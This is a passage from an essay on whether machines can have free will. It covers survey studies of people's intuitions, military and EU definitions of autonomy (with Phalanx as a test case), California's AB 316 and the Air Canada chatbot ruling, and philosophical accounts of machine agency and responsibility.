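Real machines are less like people than these robots are. In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked 25 people in Spain about John, a man sitting in an autonomous vehicle. In one version, John isn't touching the steering wheel, and the question is "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" In the other, he is touching it, and the question is "Did John act freely?" Each participant answered yes or no to both questions.

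Participants in Astobiza's study ascribed free will to John significantly more than to the car (*p* < 0.002), though the results section doesn't give the number of yes answers. They also answered questions about photographs of a humanoid robot called Sophia and a group of human presenters, such as whether each feels fear, can think and can plan. Astobiza concludes that people ascribe neither minds nor free will to artificial systems.

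Twenty-five volunteers are too few to support a conclusion about the general public, and Astobiza advises caution. The question is also ambiguous. A car that drives with nobody touching the wheel acts freely if acting freely only means operating autonomously. Astobiza understands free will as control of oneself, other objects or a situation, and the car arguably has free will by that definition. If people still answered no, they probably had a more demanding idea in mind, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show what it was.

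### Fries in a deterministic universe

Computers normally run deterministically, so it matters whether ordinary people think determinism rules out free will. Most philosophers who took the PhilPapers survey leaned towards thinking it doesn't. In *Freedom and Chance*, Carstensen (2021) put the question to 158 people without a philosophy degree, whom he recruited online.

Every participant read about a deterministic universe in which a man decides to have French fries or to get married. If time went back to the moment before his decision, he would make the same decision every time. Participants also read about a second universe. Some read only that earlier events there do not completely cause later ones. Others read that everything there is a matter of probabilities, so that in the replays the man sometimes has fries and sometimes salad, much as Alice sometimes lies in van Inwagen's replays.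 After each story, Carstensen asked whether free will is possible in that universe.

He also checked whether people had understood the stories, because earlier researchers had found two common mistakes. Some people take determinism to mean that beliefs and desires have no effect on what anyone does, so they deny that anyone is free. But under determinism a person's desires can still cause her actions, even if something else caused her desires. This mistake makes people look more like incompatibilists than they are. Other people miss that the universe in the story is deterministic and assume that the man could still change his mind, which makes them look more like compatibilists than they are.

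| Universe | Free will is possible (all answers) | Free will is possible (only answers from those who understood the story) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 31.7% | 42.0% |
| Earlier events don't completely cause later ones | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Everything is a matter of probabilities | 61.9% | 90.7% |

Carstensen concludes that ordinary people think free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. Only 31 people understood both of their stories. Of these, 20 thought free will was possible in the universe without determinism but not in the deterministic one, and seven thought it was possible in both. If this is right, the luck argument does not trouble most people, at least for a choice like the one in the stories, between fries and salad.

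A second experiment compared dualists, who believe that the mind is a separate substance from the body, with physicalists, who believe that everything is physical. The two groups' ideas of free will seemed to differ only because physicalists tended to think that determinism makes mental states powerless, and the difference vanished when Carstensen corrected for this. In 2025 Carstensen and three colleagues published an article whose title states the same conclusion, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*.

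These results are less decisive than that title suggests. More than two thirds of the answers about the deterministic universe came from people who had misunderstood it, and the minority who understood it may not think like everyone else. Even among the answers from people who understood, 42% allowed for free will.

People's judgments also depend on the kind of story they are given. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people tend to say determinism would undermine responsibility when the question is abstract, but not when they read about a concrete case of wrongdoing. Carstensen deliberately chose decisions with no moral significance, so a jury that had just heard how a deterministic robot crushed a worker's hand might be more willing to call the robot responsible than his figures suggest.

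### Chatbots and language-model agents

A language-model agent is unlike both the imaginary robots and the car. It has no body, but it can discuss its options and apologise for its mistakes. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) studies how people perceive mind and morality in different kinds of AI, but not free will. It summarises earlier research in which people credited AI systems with a moderate capacity to plan and act but little capacity to feel. People also thought the systems were moderately capable of doing right or wrong, but could hardly be wronged themselves.

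Given this pattern, if Monroe and his colleagues are right that people look for a capacity to choose, people should attribute a moderate amount of free will to a language-model agent. If Nahmias and colleagues are right that people look for emotions, they should attribute very little to it, unless the agent talks convincingly about its feelings.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same agent doing the same task, with and without remarks such as "I was worried about getting this wrong." If the remarks raised people's ratings of the agent's free will, their judgments would depend partly on how an agent talks, not just on how it selects its actions. A company could then make its product seem freer by changing how it talks.

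### What the surveys can settle

Surveys are good evidence of what people mean by "choice". A philosopher who claims to use the ordinary concept but defines free will in a way hardly anyone recognises may be describing a different concept. She can still argue that her definition is better, but she can't cite common sense to support it.

Judgments about free will may also help predict whom people will blame when a robot hurts somebody, which manufacturers would want to know in advance, but it is safer to ask about blame directly. In the second study by Nahmias and colleagues, describing the robots as conscious slightly raised their ratings for free will but not for responsibility. Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, report experiments suggesting that ordinary people don't think responsibility requires free will, although List, Martela and most philosophers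 in the tradition think it does.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If so, people may blame a robot that causes harm by accident more than they would blame a person who did the same, even if nobody thinks the robot chose to do it.

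However, no survey can show that a machine chooses freely. If everyone in Astobiza's study had said that the car acted freely, we would have learned only about the participants. The students in Georgia were judging imaginary robots, and the researchers told them that some had feelings. With a real agent, someone has to examine how it works and what it does. Similarly, a survey could establish that people call a drink alcoholic if it contains alcohol, but someone would still have to test whether a particular drink does.

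### Is common sense on List's side?

The 2014 experiments fit List's theory well. An intentional and independent choice is close to what he requires, and people didn't insist on a soul. He can also treat the public's doubts about existing machines as mistakes about the machines rather than about free will. Someone who assumes every robot follows a fixed script might well change her mind after watching Voyager revise its plans.

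List's view that free will doesn't require consciousness fits less well. He could say that people care about the capacity to choose, and doubt that a robot without feelings has it. But in the second study, students thought robots without consciousness could reason and reflect about as well as conscious ones, and still gave them slightly less free will. Perhaps the students doubted that such robots want anything, in which case the robots would fail List's first condition, but the study didn't ask about this separately. Since the effect was small, it would be rash to conclude from this study that people ordinarily think free will requires consciousness, though Shepherd's results also suggest this.

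Determinism is the most awkward subject for List. He cites the 2025 article by Carstensen and colleagues as evidence that people think of a free choice as a fork in the road, which supports his second condition, alternative possibilities. But he also holds that a system can have such alternatives even if it is deterministic at a lower level. Most participants in the article's first experiment who understood both stories denied that free will is possible in a deterministic universe. List can't comfortably rely on their intuition that free choice requires alternatives while ignoring that they think determinism rules those alternatives out.

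List could reply that the story about the deterministic universe stressed that the man's beliefs, desires and decision all had to occur exactly as they did, but didn't mention that a coarser description of him as an agent might leave both fries and salad open. To find out whether people accept List's kind of alternatives, researchers would have to explain the two levels of description and then ask whether the man could have had the salad. This would be difficult, given how many people misunderstood the simpler story.

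## Definitions of machine autonomy in weapons policy and law

A government that wants to control autonomous machines can define "autonomous" for itself, whatever surveys show people ordinarily mean by a free choice. Some official bodies have defined it by something like human understanding and choice, and others have asked only whether a person has to step in while the machine is running. As a result, a gun that has defended warships since the 1980s counts as autonomous under the American definition, but it did not under the British one.

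### Understanding a commander's intent

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2011) gives a demanding definition of autonomy that the three British armed services agreed on. An *automated* aircraft follows rules set in advance, and anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An *autonomous* system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses this understanding and what it perceives to decide on a course of action "from a number of alternatives". People may still supervise it, but it doesn't depend on their oversight. Its individual actions may be unpredictable.

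Suppose a commander wants an aircraft to keep a road safe for a convoy. If the aircraft is automated, someone has to turn that goal into rules, such as flying between two points and reporting any vehicle that stops. An autonomous aircraft would work out for itself what keeping the road safe involves, and might leave the road to inspect a nearby hill.

The ministry thought such a system would in effect be self-aware and need to understand its situation as well as a human does. No unmanned aircraft then in service or in development met that standard. The ministry expected manufacturers to describe increasingly complex aircraft as autonomous, but it wanted its own staff to call them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

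Requiring a machine to understand orders and decide among alternatives is a criterion of choice but not of free will. Deciding among alternatives resembles List's second condition, and understanding an order is much more than McCarthy required of a chess program. But a deterministic machine could meet the criterion, as could one that never questioned its commanders' aims. A competent adult would meet it easily, since officers interpret loosely worded orders every day.

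The standard seems closer to being met now than it did in 2011. A language-model agent can take a vague request and work out the steps, which is at least part of understanding what someone intends. It is much more doubtful that any such agent understands a battlefield as well as a person does.

A more serious problem is that the ministry assumed a machine that follows rules must be predictable. A neural network that recognises tanks applies a fixed mathematical rule to each picture, but even its programmers can't predict what it will do with a very unfamiliar one. Lloyd proved something similar about deciders in general. The network isn't predictable enough to be automated in the ministry's sense, and it doesn't understand a commander's intent, so it fits neither category.

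### Selecting and engaging targets

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A weapon can therefore meet this definition without weighing alternatives or understanding why anyone wants the target destroyed.

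The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator". The new version drops the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but still defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a tank is semi-autonomous if a soldier picked the tank, however advanced the steering. This criterion is close to operational autonomy, applied to the single task of selecting and engaging targets.

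Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, shows how much the two definitions differ. In its automatic mode, it detects an approaching object, assesses whether the object is a threat and fires without human approval, although the crew can stop it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), which replaced the 2011 publication and kept its definition, gives Phalanx as an example of an automated weapon. Phalanx operates within very limited parameters set by a person and does not understand its commander's intentions. The US Department of Defense does not mention Phalanx in its directive, but the gun plainly fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, since it needs no further input from the crew after they activate it. Because the crew can intervene, it is an "operator-supervised" weapon, which the directive counts as a type of autonomous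 weapon.

The American definition is so broad that the department had to list exceptions. The directive excludes landmines, which also attack without further intervention, and autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network.

### What depends on the definition

The US Department of Defense can define autonomous weapons broadly because it doesn't ban them. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Weapons like Phalanx don't need this approval if operators supervise them and they defend crewed ships or bases against objects such as missiles, not people.

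The UK Ministry of Defence stated in 2017 that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such weapons did not exist and might never exist. It could say this only because it did not use the American definition, under which the Royal Navy already had such a weapon.

Britain has promised not to build autonomous weapons, but it defines them as machines that can understand intent, which are impossible to build, so the promise is easy to keep. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* calls this definition "narrow and futuristic" and argues that it seriously undermines the promise. (Article 36 is a campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.) The group worries that while everyone waits for a machine that can understand intent, countries could develop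 weapons that strike targets without meaningful human control.

The ministry also promised that British weapons, including automated ones, would always be under human control, but it considered it enough for a person to set the parameters of an automatic mode in advance. A person who sets a weapon to operate over a wide area for a long period has much less control over what it attacks than a sailor who can switch off Phalanx.

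The United States is also reviewing its policy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The guidance envisages a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors it. It also states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Formosa Deportiva's version of the story, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need only an update.

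A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". By the department's own definition, older weapons such as Phalanx do autonomously select and strike targets, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes them.

### Two committees in the House of Lords

In its April 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with the definitions that most other governments used. The committee thought this difference made it harder for the UK to contribute to international talks on autonomous weapons and for countries to agree on a shared definition. It recommended that the government adopt the same definition as the rest of the world, or a similar one, within eight months.

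The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition. But according to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), by July a new Ministry of Defence publication on how humans and machines work together showed some flexibility, probably because of pressure from campaigners and parliamentarians, including the Lords committee.

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 publication without replacing its definition of autonomous weapons. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a second Lords committee that examined AI in weapons in 2023, Watts agreed with critics who had objected to the phrase about higher-level intent. He suggested that people can't agree on definitions partly because each side prefers one that suits its interests. His own definition covers any weapon that uses machine autonomy to select targets and apply force without immediate human control.

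In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), the committee expressed surprise that the government had no working definition and urged it to adopt one. It proposed calling a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. This is very close to the American definition. In 2024 the government declined to adopt an official definition.

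British policy now relies on a different idea, which the Ministry of Defence set out in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could be real-time supervision or, as before, setting the parameters in advance. The change is sensible in one respect, since nobody has to decide whether a machine understands or chooses anything. But the argument is now about what counts as "appropriate", a word the American directive also uses, and a country can apply it to almost any arrangement if it doesn't have to explain why.

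### Autonomy in European policy

The European Union has used both kinds of definition, though not for weapons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules on liability for robots. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, "independently of external control or influence". Taken literally, this definition excludes every robot and every person, since all are subject to some outside influence. But Parliament added that robot autonomy is "of a purely technological nature" and that its degree depends on how sophisticated a robot's interaction with its environment is.

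The European Parliament didn't credit robots with anything like free will, but it suggested that the most sophisticated ones might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The proposal dealt with compensation rather than blame, and a company can likewise owe compensation without having free will. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter that the proposal overestimated what robots could do. In 2020 Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

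The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems in March 2018. The group understood autonomy as people's capacity to make laws for themselves and choose their own goals. It therefore concluded that autonomy "in the ethically relevant sense" belongs only to human beings, and called applying the word to machines "somewhat of a misnomer".

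The group was right that using the same word for a lawnmower and a person who governs her own life can suggest that they have something in common. But it defined autonomy by a capacity and limited it to humans, without giving a test for whether a machine has that capacity. The British definition at least described something a machine could in principle do. If a future agent examined its goals and replaced those that conflicted with its other values, the group would need a reason to deny that the agent was choosing its own goals. One possible reason is that the agent's values came from a designer, but whether that rules out choice is disputed.

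The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, describes autonomy without referring to freedom of choice. Under its definition, an AI system is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the Act's introductory text explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". An ordinary thermostat has this independence but isn't an AI system under the Act, because an AI system must also infer from its input how to produce its output, and a simple thermostat just applies a rule that somebody wrote.

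In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission lists a traditional chess program as an example of software outside the definition. McCarthy thought such a program had a little free will, so a machine can meet one respectable standard for free will without counting as AI under European law. The two are compatible because the Act is meant to decide which products have to follow certain rules, not to provide a theory of choice, and a chess program poses very little risk.

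The table applies the official definitions to Phalanx.

| Source of the definition | What a machine needs to be autonomous | Is Phalanx autonomous in automatic mode? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, until it withdrew the definition | To understand intent and decide among alternatives | No |
| US Department of Defense | To select and engage targets without further intervention | Yes |
| European Parliament, 2017 | To make decisions and carry them out without outside control | Yes, to a limited degree |
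| European Group on Ethics | To choose its own laws and goals, which the group thinks only humans can do | No |
| EU AI Act | To act with some independence from people | Yes, but this alone doesn't make it an AI system, and the Act exempts purely military systems |

### California's ban on one defence

Even where lawmakers define autonomy modestly, a company might cite an AI's autonomy as an excuse. If a firm's agent deletes a customer's records, the firm could argue that the agent acted on its own and that nobody else is to blame. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

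The law stops people from avoiding their own liability by pointing to a machine's choice. A judge doesn't have to decide whether the agent met List's conditions, because the defence fails either way. The law therefore doesn't imply that machines can't choose.

AB 316 leaves a great deal open:

- It doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The customer still has to prove her case, for instance that the firm was careless or that the product was defective.
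- Defendants can still present evidence about causation and about whether they could have foreseen the harm.
- They can still argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The firm may blame the developer, and the developer may blame the firm for giving the agent too much access.
- It doesn't define "autonomously".

Foreseeability will probably cause the most trouble. Even if a firm is barred from arguing that its agent deleted the records by itself, it can still argue that no reasonable person could have predicted the deletion. With a language-model agent, the two arguments can be nearly the same, since people often call such agents autonomous because nobody specified what they would do. A court could reasonably answer that the general risk was foreseeable even if the particular deletion was not, because someone who gives an unpredictable agent the power to delete files can foresee that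 it might delete the wrong ones.

Courts have had less than a year to interpret AB 316, so an earlier case from Canada is a better guide to how judges may respond to this kind of defence. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the reduction after his trip. When he sued, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot provided. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, saying that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

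The tribunal reached this result without a special law, so AB 316 may mostly forbid an argument that would have failed anyway. But Moffatt's case was easy, because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers. The defence would be more tempting if an agent had worked unsupervised for days and done something unrelated to its task.

### Agents without free will

Lawyers have practical reasons to leave free will out of their definitions, and some philosophers argue that ethics should leave it out as well. The best-known proposal is *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. They define an agent by three properties:

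1. Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
2. Autonomy: the agent can change its internal state without directly responding to something outside it.
3. Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

A simple thermostat is interactive, but it changes state only in response to the temperature, and its rule stays the same. A traditional chess program is both interactive and, in this sense, autonomous, since it keeps calculating while its opponent does nothing, but it doesn't adapt unless it learns from its games. Like a competent adult, Voyager has all three properties, because it stores new programs that affect what it does later.

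Unlike List, Floridi and Sanders make agency depend on the level of description that an observer adopts. They discuss a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and contains coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random to make a move, and after the game adds or removes beads depending on whether the machine won. Someone who watches many games sees a player that adapts, while someone who knows the rule for the beads sees a fixed procedure, and so no agent.

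Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a *moral* agent if it can do moral good or harm, even if it has no consciousness or feelings. They answer the objection that such agents aren't free by saying that the agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. This is the conditional reading of "could have done otherwise", and the case of Danielle and the blond puppy is a problem for it here too. But their proposal doesn't need this answer, since free will isn't one of the three properties they require of an agent.

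The advantage of this approach is that engineers can check the properties without first settling the two-thousand-year-old philosophical dispute about free will. Hospital software that gives patients the wrong dose does harm whether or not it is free, and somebody has to correct it. Floridi and Sanders say that we can hold such an agent *accountable*, meaning that people can identify it as the source of the harm and then modify, disconnect or delete it. They don't think this makes the agent *responsible*, in the sense of deserving praise or blame.

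### What else could support responsibility?

If autonomy in this weak sense doesn't make a machine responsible, responsibility must depend on something else. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon makes a strong case for separating autonomy from responsibility, although he mainly criticizes a different theory, by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman. They accept that machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense, but they hold that moral agency requires the ability to choose freely and that only humans have this ability. In their view, a traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job, but only the officer can be a moral agent.

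Tollon objects that Johnson treats human freedom as mysterious and undetermined. This commits her to libertarianism about free will, which most philosophers reject. Anyone who follows her must successfully defend libertarianism before saying anything about machines. Tollon would rather drop the "metaphysical baggage" and separate autonomy from responsibility.

Tollon illustrates this with a military drone. A person programs it with a location to attack, and it does everything else by itself after take-off. The people at the location turn out to be civilians, not terrorists. He says the drone was autonomous but not responsible, because the mistake was human. The conclusion is right, but the example is too easy. Under the American directive, the drone would probably count as only semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target. A harder case would be a drone that chose the target itself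 after its commander told it to look for terrorists.

Tollon is doubtful even about the engineering sense of autonomy. Citing the computer scientist Richard Alterman, he points out that developers prepare a system, run it, find an error and go back to preparing it. Much of the credit for what the system can do therefore belongs to its developers. This is a good reason not to call the whole process autonomous, but one can still ask whether a finished system needs help while it runs. The American definition deals with the problem by considering only what a system does "once activated".

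Tollon doesn't explain what responsibility should rest on instead. He mentions some less controversial ideas of autonomy, such as governing oneself or acting without coercion, but leaves others to develop them. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, bases an answer on how people hold each other responsible in practice. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. He already knew that breaking promises is wrong, so his friend's resentment doesn't teach him that. It mainly hurts him, so he is more likely to keep his promise next time.

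Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise directly shape only behaviour, and that an agent is responsible if it can reliably meet society's moral demands. Some robots might be able to do that without free will, consciousness or a deep understanding of moral reasons. Gogoshin grants that this falls short of full moral autonomy, but thinks a stricter requirement would probably exclude many people too.

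This seems right about part of what blame does, but people, including judges, also care about why someone behaved badly. The theory is least helpful when a robot that normally follows the rules does something terrible, because resentment wouldn't hurt the robot and it has no money to compensate anyone with. Gogoshin accepts that robots would need other forms of accountability.

The most practical approach is to hold people responsible for the machines they build and use, whether or not the machines choose anything. The UK Ministry of Defence took this position in its 2017 publication. Legal responsibility for a military action may lie with the government, the chain of command and the last person to order it. The ministry recognised that holding people responsible becomes harder to justify when a system operates for a long time in a complex environment, because its behaviour becomes less predictable.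 It concluded that whoever is legally responsible must keep supervising the system to some extent, which requires the system to maintain a two-way link to the people in charge.
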